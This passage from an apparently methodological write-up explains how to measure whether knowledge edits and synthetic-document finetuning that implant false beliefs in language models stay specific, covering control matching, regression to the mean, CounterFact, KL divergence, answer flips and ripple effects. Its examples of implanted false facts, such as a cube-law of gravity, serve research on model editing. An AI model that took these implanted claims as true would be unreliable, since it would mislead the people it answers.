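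They argued in 1973 that people with a general deficit fall furthest behind on the tests that best discriminate between able and less able people. Such tests are reliable (they give consistent scores), and their scores vary widely between people. They tend to consist of items of middling difficulty. Suppose a memory test has items of middling difficulty and a vocabulary test has very easy ones. Patients who are equally impaired in both abilities will fall further behind on the memory test, and a researcher may conclude that schizophrenia specifically affects memory.

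The remedy is to match the tests before comparing the groups. In *Psychological Bulletin*, Chapman and Chapman recommended using only normal subjects to match the tests on reliability, on the distribution of scores, and on the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty. *The Perfect Match!*, a tutorial on studies of children with neurodevelopmental conditions, describes a similar design, in which researchers made a social and a non-social picture-matching task equally hard for typically developing people and then gave both to autistic people. For a language model, the equivalent is to match items on the unaltered model's answers. Matching on the altered model's answers would remove the difference the researcher wants to measure.

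Knight and Silverstein (2001), in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, object that adjusting tests until they match changes what they measure. They also cite evidence that a change in reliability can make a test either better or worse at separating the groups, which contradicts an assumption behind the matching. Strauss (2001), in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits* in the same journal issue, answers criticisms of matching by arguing that researchers can match tests while watching for changes in what they measure, and that without matching they may mistake a difference in sensitivity for a specific deficit. Green, Horan and Sugar (2012), in *Has the Generalized Deficit Become the Generalized Criticism?*, accept that the problem is important but complain that critics often raise it where it doesn't apply.

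Knight and Silverstein's objection also applies to language models. A researcher might make an easy control question harder by adding a double negative or a misleading option, but the question would then test reading as well as knowledge. It is safer to search a large pool for factual questions that the model already answers less reliably. This is much easier with language models than with patients, because the researcher can test the unaltered model on thousands of candidate questions.

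Green and colleagues' complaint is also relevant. If the controls are easier to damage than the targeted items, uniform damage would make the margin negative, so it cannot explain a positive margin.

### What to match

Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, name familiarity with the material or the task as a separate source of false differential deficits. Matching on difficulty alone is therefore not enough. The main variables for language models are these:

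| Variable | How a mismatch can create a false margin |
|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy and confidence | Losing 1 unit of log-odds costs 24 points at 70% and 3 points at 98% |
| How common the fact is | A model may lose a rarely mentioned fact more easily than a common one, even if it starts out equally confident in both |
| Question format | Damage to one way of answering affects only the questions that require it |
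| Number of options | If 40% of known facts turn into guesses, accuracy falls by 20 points with two options and 30 with four |
| Answer length | If every word of an answer keeps 90% of its probability, a one-word answer keeps 90% and a five-word answer 59% |
| Wording | Long or negated questions also require reading skill, and finetuning may make the model more familiar with the phrasing of the targeted items |

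Researchers need to match control items to targeted items on the spread of the model's confidence as well as its average. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% on every targeted item, while the controls consist of 70 items at 98% and 30 at 5%. Both sets average about 70%, but a uniform loss of 1 unit of log-odds lowers the average by 24 points on the targeted items and only 3 on the controls.

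The study by Kean and Boix-Adsera shows how much the format can matter. They looked for a small set of directions in a model's activations that supports logical inference, then removed it while the model ran. Their intervention affects an ability instead of a belief, but the claim of specificity has the same form. Removing two directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B and one in those of Gemma-4-12B was enough to lower accuracy on syllogisms, averaged over the two models, from 0.99 to about chance (0.51). Factual knowledge, working memory and arithmetic hardly changed.

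The syllogism questions asked the model to answer 1 for "valid" and 2 for "invalid", so the intervention might have destroyed its ability to choose between these two labels rather than its ability to reason logically. To test this, the researchers took two-option questions from MMLU and asked each one twice, with the options labelled 1 and 2 or A and B. Before the intervention, Qwen scored 0.805 with numbers and 0.799 with letters, and Gemma scored 0.851 and 0.857. Since the questions were the same and the baselines almost equal, difficulty could not explain a difference between the two versions after the intervention.

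In the last layer tested, removing the "logic" directions from Qwen lowered its score on the numbered version to 0% but did not affect the lettered version. These directions evidently controlled the output of "1" and "2". A researcher who used only the lettered version as a control would have seen no side effect and could have concluded that the intervention was specific to logic. The contrast was smaller in Gemma, where scores fell in every format.

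The middle-layer result passes this check and is also a crossover. The syllogism score started above the MMLU score and ended well below it, so rescaling the scores cannot remove the difference between them.

Two tests can have equal baselines without measuring comparable things, as another of Kean and Boix-Adsera's controls shows. In an early version of a deduction task, every false statement mentioned a category that was absent from the premises, so a model could answer by checking whether the word appeared there. Qwen scored 0.998 on this version and 0.736 after the researchers removed the shortcut. The early version would have matched the syllogisms almost perfectly in accuracy, even though it required no deduction.

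### Matching, stratifying and regression adjustment

*Matching* pairs each targeted item with a control that has similar values on these variables and discards the other controls. Anyone can check the result by reading the pairs. But close matches on six variables are hard to find, and discarding controls makes the estimate of the control effect less precise.

*Stratifying* divides both sets into bands of baseline confidence, computes a margin within each band, and averages the margins, weighted by the number of targeted items in each band. Suppose baseline confidence is 98% on 20 of 100 targeted items and 70% on the other 80. For the controls, it is 98% on 90 of 100 items and 70% on the other 10. Under the uniform damage described earlier, the targeted items lose 19.7 points on average and the controls 5.3, which gives a false margin of about 14 points. The margin within each band is zero,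 so the stratified margin is also zero. But the lower band gets 80% of the weight and contains only 10 controls, so the uncertainty is large.

*Regression adjustment* keeps every item and fits an equation such as

d_i = a + M × target_i + b × baseline_i + error

where d_i is the loss on item *i* and target_i is 1 for targeted items and 0 for controls. The coefficient M is the adjusted margin. More variables, such as answer length, can go into the same equation. The method depends on the equation having the right shape, which is a serious weakness if the two sets barely overlap.

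Suppose half the controls start at 99% and half at 95%, and every targeted item starts at 70%. Damage that lowers every item's log-odds by 1 reduces the 99% controls by 1.7 points, the 95% controls by 7.5 and the targeted items by 23.8. The unadjusted margin is +19 points, even though the damage is uniform. A straight line through the two groups of controls predicts a loss of 44 points at 70%, so the adjusted margin is −20, which is about as wrong in the opposite direction.

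For most studies, it is probably best to match targeted and control items on format, number of options and answer length when writing the questions, and then to stratify by baseline confidence. Regression can adjust for small remaining differences where the two sets overlap. If no controls have a baseline near that of the targeted items, the researcher needs to find some, because statistical adjustment cannot replace them. These steps apply separately at each distance from the target, since near controls may concern more obscure facts than far ones.

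### Eligibility filters and regression to the mean

Researchers may keep only items that the model answered correctly before the intervention, since a model can't lose a fact it never knew. This *eligibility filter* also keeps lucky guesses, which the model may get wrong when retested. Items selected for a high score tend to score lower the next time, which is called *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 targeted facts and guesses on the other 60. On two-option questions it gets about 70 right, and the filter keeps those 70, so its baseline on them is 100%. If the researcher rewords the questions and asks the unaltered model again, it gets the 40 known facts and about half of the 30 lucky guesses right, or about 55 out of 70. Accuracy appears to have fallen by 21 points. The table compares this with three possible sets of controls. In the well-known set, the model knows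 96 facts and guesses on 4.

| Items | Number kept | First score | Second score | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, filtered | 70 | 100% | 79% | 21 points |
| Equally hard controls, unfiltered | 100 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Equally hard controls, filtered | 70 | 100% | 79% | 21 points |
| Well-known controls, filtered | 98 | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

Filtering only the targeted items creates a false margin of 21 points from noise. Filtering both sets removes this margin if the sets were equally hard before filtering. If the controls are well known, a false margin of 20 points remains, and the difference in difficulty that causes it is no longer visible because both sets now have a baseline of 100%.

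A model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat its lucky guesses when asked exactly the same question, so running the unaltered model a second time would not identify them. But almost any change to the weights can change these guesses, because another answer is almost as probable.

Matching on a noisy baseline has a similar effect. Thorndike (1942) showed that this happens whenever researchers match groups on one measure and then compare them on another that doesn't correlate perfectly with it. Suppose control facts average 95% and targeted facts 60%, and a researcher picks facts from both sets that scored 80%. By chance, the chosen controls probably scored lower than they usually would, and the chosen targeted facts higher. If lasting differences between facts account for four-fifths of the variance in scores within each set, a second test of the unaltered model will give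 about 83% for the controls and 76% for the targeted facts, a false margin of 7 points.

The solution is to choose the items with one set of wordings and measure them, before and after the intervention, with another. In the filtering example, the targeted baseline would then be 79% instead of 100%, and the apparent loss would vanish. A stricter filter also helps. If the model has to get a fact right in five wordings, and guesses are independent across wordings, only about 2 of the 60 guessed facts will pass.

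## Damage that the control score does not register

Even when control items match the targeted items in difficulty, format and confidence, the score on them may not change when an intervention damages the model's knowledge. The best evidence on this problem comes from research on knowledge editing, because the field has relied on a few standard control scores since 2022 and several groups have checked what those scores miss.

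### CounterFact and its neighbourhood prompts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, an editing method that makes one small, computed change to a single feed-forward layer. They first tested it on ZsRE, an existing set of questions whose controls are unrelated facts. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these controls correctly, and after edits by seven methods the figure was between 23.2% and 24.9%. They concluded that this score is not sensitive to damage. Side effects are most likely on facts about neighbouring subjects, and a fact drawn from a large pool is rarely about one of these.

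They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with near controls called *neighbourhood prompts*. The construction has four steps:

1. Take a true fact, such as that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is French, and choose a false answer to implant, such as English.
2. Find other subjects with the same true answer, such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum.
3. Write an unfinished sentence about each of them, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is".
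4. After the edit, compare the probabilities of "French" and "English" as the next word, and count the item as correct if "French" is more probable.

The *neighbourhood score* is the share of items the model gets right, and it revealed damage that ZsRE had not. Ordinary finetuning lowered GPT-2 XL's score on the ZsRE controls by only one point, but it lowered the neighbourhood score from 78% to 40%, because the finetuned model also preferred the new answer for many of the neighbours. With ROME, the neighbourhood score was 75%.

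The neighbourhood score can detect only this kind of spillover. Suppose a model assigns probability to only four languages for Montesquieu. The table shows three possible results of the Darrieux edit.

| | French | English | German | Latin | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Edit A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Edit B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Yes |
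| Edit C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |

After edit A the model's most probable answer is German, and after edit B the possible answers are almost equally probable. Both items still count as correct because French remains slightly more probable than English.

Meng and colleagues also found a side effect that none of their automatic scores had shown. They asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with either ROME or a constrained form of finetuning. The volunteers found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent, although the two methods had almost identical fluency scores on GPT-2 XL (621.9 and 621.4).

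### Putting the edited fact before the control question

Neighbourhood prompts, by design, never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, suspected that side effects would appear when the prompt did mention it. Their test set, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact before each of the same neighbourhood prompts, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. FT-L is constrained finetuning, and MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

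| Model | Plain prompt | Edited fact first | Loss against unedited, plain | Loss against unedited, edited fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | – | – |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 4 | 9 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 4 | 30 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 1 | 23 |

The unedited model also loses 20 points when the false sentence comes first, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read. Comparing ROME's 33% with the unedited model's 83% on plain prompts would therefore overstate the loss due to the edit as 50 points instead of 30.

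The new prompts also moved FT-L from joint last to first among the methods. But FT-L may do less damage because it edits less thoroughly. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 48% of reworded questions after FT-L and on 99% after ROME.

To detect changes in other words, such as a rise for "Vatican" after an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares the probability P(w) of every possible next word w before the edit with its probability P*(w) afterwards:

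KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

The divergence is zero if the two models give identical predictions, and it has no upper limit. It grows most when the edit takes probability away from words that the original model favoured. In the Montesquieu example, the divergence is 0.67 for edit A, 0.65 for edit B and 0.44 for edit C. Edit C has the smallest divergence but is the only one that lowers the neighbourhood score.

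On GPT-J, putting the edited fact first made the divergence about 5 times as large for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for FT-L. The published values seem too small to be sums over the vocabulary, which the formula calls for. For ROME, the average gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the implanted one was 0.23 lower than in the unedited model. That drop requires a divergence of at least 0.026, but the published figure is 0.000018. The researchers may have averaged over the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries instead of summing them, which would not affect the comparison between methods.

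Naming the edited subject in a prompt is enough to cause much larger failures. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* tested GPT-J on 1,683 edits with three kinds of control prompt. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the plain prompt is a question about where the Louvre is, and the distracting prompt states the edited fact before the same question. The relation prompt is a question about another attribute of the edited subject, such as the tower's colour. An item counts as correct if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than "New York".

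| Model | Plain | Distracting | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| ROME | 79.5% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
| PMET | 81.5% | 39.8% | 27.7% |

With ROME, the implanted answer was more probable than the true one in 21% of cases before the edit and in almost 100% afterwards, a target effect of 79 points on the same scale. The specificity margin is therefore 76 points with plain prompts and 11 with relation prompts. MEMIT has no control loss with plain prompts, yet when asked for the colour of the Eiffel Tower, a model edited with it usually assigns a higher probability to "New York" than to the real colour.

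The cause seems to be the model's attention, which lets each word draw on earlier words in the text. After an edit, parts of the attention layers gave far too much weight to the edited subject. When the researchers restored the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the implanted answer fell by 54% on one of the two failing tasks and by 90% on the other. The edited model therefore still has much of the knowledge it seems to have lost, but it answers wrongly when the subject comes up. With the cake belief, this problem would affect every conversation about cakes.

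### Reference answers that the model never gave

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined control scores in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 control questions from ZsRE and used a second language model to judge whether each response agreed with the test set's reference answer. About 33% did. On a version of CounterFact, 51% did. They then computed the usual scores separately for the questions where the response agreed with the reference answer and those where it did not.

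| Test set and score | Model agreed with the reference | Model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ZsRE, token accuracy | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, exact match | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact, old answer against new | 97.6% | 81.2% |

The model's answers to two-thirds of the ZsRE controls did not match the reference even before an edit, so these items add almost nothing but noise to a control effect. An eligibility filter could remove them, but the earlier warning about regression to the mean applies.

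*Exact match* requires the model to produce the reference answer word for word. A model that answers "MIT" gets no credit if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". This is why a model that agreed with the reference still scored 0.5%. A score that low can fall by at most half a percentage point, however much damage an intervention does.

*Token accuracy* is more lenient. The researcher gives the model the question and the reference answer, and checks at each position whether the answer's next token is the model's top prediction. Once the model has read "Massachusetts", it will probably predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The score therefore measures how predictable the answer's wording is as well as what the model knows. Comparing the old answer with the new one has a similar weakness, because one may be a more common phrase.

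If an edit erased every control fact that the model knew, the model would answer those questions like the ones it had never known. Token accuracy on ZsRE, averaged over both groups of questions, would then drop by only one point, from about 38.6% to 37.6%. On CounterFact, the old-against-new score would drop from about 90% to 81%. A researcher who reported either drop as the control effect would greatly understate the damage.

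### Comparing the altered model with the original

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and measuring how far the model's output has moved. They use two measures, both taken at the end of the question, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. One is the KL divergence. The other is *top-k overlap*, the share of the k most probable next words that are the same before and after the edit:

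overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Here A and B are the sets of the k most probable words in the two models. With k = 1, the overlap is the share of questions on which the top word stays the same. In the Montesquieu example, edit A changes the top word from French to German, so the top-1 overlap is 0. The two most probable words change from French and Latin to German and French, so the top-2 overlap is one half.

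To see which measures respond to damage, the researchers made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and varied its protection of other knowledge. MEMIT chooses a weight change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum makes the keys kᵢ of the edited facts lead to their new values mᵢ. The second penalises any effect on the keys kⱼ of other text, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A lower λ should mean more side effects. These are the results for Llama:

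| λ | CounterFact: old against new | KL | Top-1 | ZsRE: token accuracy | KL | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.02 | 95% | 39.4% | 0.05 | 83% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.13 | 87% | 42.2% | 0.45 | 56% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7% | 0.43 | 77% | 43.4% | 0.66 | 44% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.54 | 74% | 43.1% | 0.76 | 38% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.55 | 74% | 42.9% | 1.03 | 29% |

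On CounterFact, the old-against-new score varies by only 2.6 points across the whole range, while the top-1 overlap falls by 26 points. Token accuracy on ZsRE rises after the edits, so the control effect would be negative. In an extreme case from another model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with λ at 1,500), token accuracy rose from 38.6% to 39.1% after the edits, but the top word stayed the same on only 5.6% of the questions.

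The evidence against the old-against-new score is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The score ranked the settings almost correctly on Llama (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect) and perfectly on Qwen, where it also fell by 17 points. Its main fault is that it can be far too insensitive in some models, and researchers can't know in advance which ones.

The experiment is also somewhat circular. The penalty limits changes to the model's internal values, so a measure of change in the output will vary with the penalty's strength. The experiment confirms that the new measures detect change, but not that the change is loss of knowledge. Liu and colleagues accept that the strength of the penalty does not fully determine how specific an edit is.

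The researchers then compared ten editing methods. On CounterFact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had nearly equal old-against-new scores (87.7% and 87.2%), but AlphaEdit's divergence was higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.43. On ZsRE, AdaEdit raised token accuracy by more than 9 points over the unedited model, yet the top word stayed the same on only 14% of questions. The researchers argue that a good measure should rank the methods similarly on both test sets. For Llama, the rank correlation between the test sets was 0.97 with top-1 overlap and 0.28 with exact match. They also report −0.09 for the more lenient scores, but this is the correlation between the old-against-new score on one test set and token accuracy on the other, so some disagreement is expected.

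### Harmless changes of wording

These measures can register a change in wording even when the model has lost no knowledge. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia begins its answer with "The" 90% of the time, as in "The capital is Canberra", and with "Canberra" the other 10%. If an edit reverses these two figures, the divergence is 1.76 and the top word changes, although the model gives the correct capital as reliably as before. In the Montesquieu example, a real loss of knowledge gave a divergence of only 0.65.

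Much of the change on ZsRE could be of this kind. Each edit pairs a question with a bare answer, often just a name, so 2,000 edits may teach a chat model to reply with a name instead of a full sentence. Exact matches on the controls rose from 0.2% to 5.2% at the usual setting, which is consistent with this explanation. A top-1 overlap of 44% therefore does not mean that the model lost 56% of the control facts.

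Researchers can reduce the problem by restricting how the model can answer. They can offer fixed options and compute the divergence over those options alone, or start the answer themselves ("The capital of Australia is") so that the next word has to state the fact. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences that already come close to this, yet the usual setting still changed Llama's top word on 23% of them, which is harder to explain as rewording.

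With open questions, someone has to compare the meaning of the answers before and after the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, score locality as the share of answers that stay the same after an edit. Their controls ask about another attribute of the edited subject, such as who runs OpenAI after an edit about its chief scientist. For most of the seven methods they tested, fewer than 40% of answers stayed the same on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. One method, which only states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights, scored just 60% on Llama3-8B. The score can therefore fall even when no knowledge has been lost from the weights.

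A low divergence is more informative than a high one because it rules out any sizeable change at the position where the researcher measured it, though later parts of the answer may still differ. For example, two models may both begin with "Massachusetts" and then name different institutions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the first word doesn't capture everything about a response. A high divergence can at least help the researcher choose which answers to read.

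KL divergence values also don't carry over well between studies. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Within one model and one body of text, the share of positions where the top word changed was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. Across models and texts, the constant of proportionality varied fourfold. A divergence of 0.1 can therefore mean many more changed words in one study than in another, and a tolerance set for one model may not suit the next.

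*Total variation*, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, was much more consistent. The share of changed top words was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, so a value of 0.10 means roughly one top word in ten has changed. Felicio adds that closeness to the original model and accuracy on tasks do not always go together, so total variation cannot replace a test of knowledge either.

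### Gains and losses that cancel

Losses and gains on the control items often cancel in the net loss. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Compression has no target, so it makes a good comparison for general damage. Across seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers *flipped* from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

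Dutta and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain why right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips balance, even though a question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one. When Llama2-70b answered an MMLU question correctly, its top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more easily. One form of compression changed 5% of this model's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones.

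Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 control questions right, and an intervention changes 8% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The model loses 40 right answers. Of the 100 wrong answers that change, suppose 40 become right and 60 change to another wrong option.

| Change | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 40 |
| Wrong to right | 40 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 60 |
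| Net loss | 0 |
| All changed answers | 140 |

The intervention changed 14% of the model's answers to questions it should not have affected, but the control effect is zero, so the specificity margin equals the target effect. Dutta and colleagues do not count changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may not care about them. A researcher who claims to have changed only one belief should count them, since replacing one false belief with another is also a side effect. On MMLU, including these changes would have raised their counts by 43%.

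Flips should not replace the net loss in the margin, because an answer that changes from wrong to right would then count as damage. If a researcher computes a margin from flips, they should count flips on both the targeted and control items. In the earlier example, 42 of 100 targeted answers and 9 of 100 control answers flipped, which gives a margin of 33 points instead of the 35 points calculated from net loss.

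Most flips occur on questions where the model found two answers almost equally probable, so they do not show that it lost a stable belief. To find the flips that do, researchers can ask each control question in several wordings before the intervention, then separately count the flips on questions the model answered correctly in every wording. Suppose the model in the last example had answered 300 of the 1,000 questions correctly in every wording. If 2 of the 40 losses come from those 300, the intervention mostly disturbed guesses, but if 30 do, the model has lost a tenth of its settled beliefs. The net loss is zero in both cases.

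## Consequences of the new belief versus collateral change

Some items that look like good near controls are unusable because a successful intervention should change their answers. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, give the example of changing a model's belief about the footballer Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. If the change succeeds, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should also change, and therefore its answer about his time zone. A researcher looking for "other attributes of the same subject" could easily use all three questions as controls.

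Suppose 30 of 100 controls are really consequences of this kind. A coherent edit and an isolated edit each change 90 of 100 targeted answers and 2 of the 70 control answers unrelated to Messi's club. The coherent edit also updates all 30 consequences, while the isolated edit updates none.

| Edit | Target effect | Control effect, all 100 items | Margin | Control effect, 70 independent items | Margin |
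|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 90 | 32 | 58 | 2.9 | 87.1 |
| Isolated | 90 | 2 | 88 | 2.9 | 87.1 |

With the mixed controls, the isolated edit seems 30 points more specific, even though the edited model's answers place Messi's club in Miami but his home in Paris.

### The conditional-probability test

Let R be the claim that the intervention implants and B the statement that an item tests. B can serve as a control for R only if

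P(B | R) ≈ P(B)

P(B) is the probability that a well-informed judge gives to B, and P(B | R) is the probability the same judge would give to B after learning that R is true. For "Messi was born in Argentina", both are close to 1. For "Messi lives in France", P(B | R) is much lower than P(B).

The test covers statistical inference as well as entailment. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes entailment, where accepting some facts forces us to accept another, from statistical inference, which doesn't guarantee its conclusion. Inferring Messi's time zone is statistical, since he could play in Miami and live elsewhere, but the question still fails as a control.

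Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built an artificial world in which they could calculate these probabilities exactly. They trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about 100,000 facts, adapted from the public database Wikidata, with known dependencies between some of them. For example, a person's place of education affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gives the ideal response to each edit. To predict an occupation, it averages over the schools the person may have attended:

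P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose 60% of people who attended a certain architecture school are architects, compared with 2% of everyone else. Someone with a 5% chance of having attended the school then has a 4.9% chance of being an architect. An edit that raises the chance of attendance to 95% should raise the chance of being an architect to 57%.

The language model did not make such inferences. When an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model's accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 1%. Its accuracy on the edited facts was 100%, and its accuracy on facts about other subjects changed by at most one percentage point. Anyone who checked only those two measures would think the edits were almost perfectly specific. Hase and colleagues caution that a larger model might do better.

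Outside an artificial world, the probabilities have to come from judges. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines what follows from an edit as whatever a language model can deduce from a prompt containing the edit and the relevant background facts. The judging model can be more capable than the one under study. But a false sentence in the prompt can also lower accuracy on unrelated facts, as it did for the unedited model in CounterFact+, so a researcher using this method should compare R with an unrelated false sentence of similar length.

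The test also needs a tolerance. If the researcher accepts differences of up to 0.02 between the two probabilities, a perfectly coherent edit could produce a control effect of 2 points.

### Sorting the items before the experiment

The sorting takes four steps:

1. Write down the claim and the background facts that stay fixed. In synthetic document finetuning, the universe context supplies much of this background, so R should be the whole context and not just its main claim. Slocum and colleagues found that documents implanted a belief better when they agreed with the universe context and reinforced it directly, while realism mattered much less.
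2. Collect candidate items and ask several judges, who have seen no results, to estimate P(B) and P(B | R) for each.
3. Sort the items using thresholds chosen in advance.
4. Keep the classes fixed once the altered model has answered. Otherwise, the researcher could excuse any damaged control as an unforeseen consequence.

The thresholds in this table are only examples.

| Class | Rule | Example for Messi's move | Use |
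|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | B says the same as R | Which club does Messi play for? | Targeted item |
| Negation | B directly denies R | True or false: Messi does not play for Inter Miami | Targeted item, with "false" as the implanted answer |
| Consequence | The probabilities differ by more than 0.2 | Which league does Messi play in? | Consequence item |
| Independent fact | They differ by less than 0.02 | Where was Messi born? | Control item |
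| Doubtful case | The difference lies in between, or the judges disagree | Does Messi speak English at home? | Separate report |

Negations belong in their own class because a model may accept a claim without rejecting its denial. In Hase and colleagues' artificial world, one edited model gave a high probability to a new fact about where a writer had studied, but still did not rate the sentence as "true".

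EVEDIT shows one way to handle the doubtful class. It has five related questions for each edit, one of which must be unanswerable from the description of the edit. The correct answer to that question is "I don't know".

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, an example from Hase and colleagues' 2024 paper. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. Their nationalities can't be controls, because at least one has to change and the claim doesn't determine which. The claim lacks what Liu, Yu and colleagues call a "deduction anchor", a set of old facts that stay true throughout the edit. If the researcher holds Trudeau's nationality fixed, Obama becomes Canadian and the question about his nationality becomes an ordinary consequence item, but this raises further questions, such as whether he could have been president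 of the United States.

Without an anchor, a loss of confidence may be reasonable. Liu, Yu and colleagues told models that one city was near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain, and the effect seemed larger in models that reasoned better. A researcher who used the question as a control would count this loss of confidence as damage.

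Statistical connections cause a different difficulty, because it is often unclear how much one belief should change another. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should revise the probability that the species is venomous, but few people could say by how much. Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, treat "a viper is venomous" as neutral with respect to "a viper is a vertebrate". That is compatible with revising the probability for the new species, because anyone who knows that an animal is a viper is already almost certain that it is venomous. The venom question can therefore be a control for vipers, but for the new species it belongs in the doubtful class unless a zoologist can supply the probabilities.

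A false law of physics leaves few near controls. Take the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and suppose the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface stays as measured. Doubling the distance now cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r and speed v, gravity must supply an acceleration of v²/r, so

v²/r ∝ 1/r³, which gives v ∝ 1/r

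Under the false law, the time for one orbit, 2πr/v, is proportional to r², whereas under the real law it is proportional to r^1.5. A planet four times as far from its star as another would therefore take 16 times as long to orbit, not 8. Circular orbits would also become unstable, so a small disturbance could send a planet spiralling towards its star or away from it. The false law therefore affects answers about tides, satellites, comets and the age of the solar system.

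Other questions are hard to classify. The force between electric charges also falls with the square of distance, and one judge may see this as a separate law while another expects it to match the law of gravitation. The safest near controls are definitions, such as the unit of force, and parts of physics where gravity plays little role, such as the relation between voltage and current. If the model still answers these correctly, it has kept some physics, but we learn little about whether it has kept its knowledge of gravitation.

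Hase and colleagues mention an even more extreme claim, that the moon is made of cheese. Nobody can list its consequences with confidence. For example, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. A claim with fewer consequences is better for demonstrating specificity.

### Entailed facts, neutral facts and RippleEdits

The 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues was an early attempt to measure the consequences of an updated belief separately from unrelated facts. It tested models with about 100 million parameters and added two scores to the usual ones, one of which is accuracy on facts that the updated belief entails. Correcting a model's beliefs about claims such as "a viper is a vertebrate" raised its accuracy on entailed claims such as "a viper has a brain" from 58% to 76%.

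The other score is the share of answers that stay the same on "local neutral" facts, which concern the same subject but don't logically follow from the update. After updates with the paper's own method, 48% of these answers stayed the same, compared with 64% for randomly chosen facts. The two scores come from different datasets, so they can't be combined into a margin for any one edit.

Logical neutrality is also weaker than the conditional-probability test. In one of the paper's examples, the update is about the chemist Mary Good's awards, which include a place in the Arkansas Women's Hall of Fame. The neutral question is where she studied, and the answer is the University of Arkansas. The award doesn't entail the degree but makes it considerably more likely.

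Cohen and colleagues went further with RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests both kinds of fact for the same edit. According to the paper's abstract, it contains 5,000 edits, though its three subsets add up to 4,000. The table shows the benchmark's six criteria for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings | Now include Prince |
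| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) | Now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson | Still his sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

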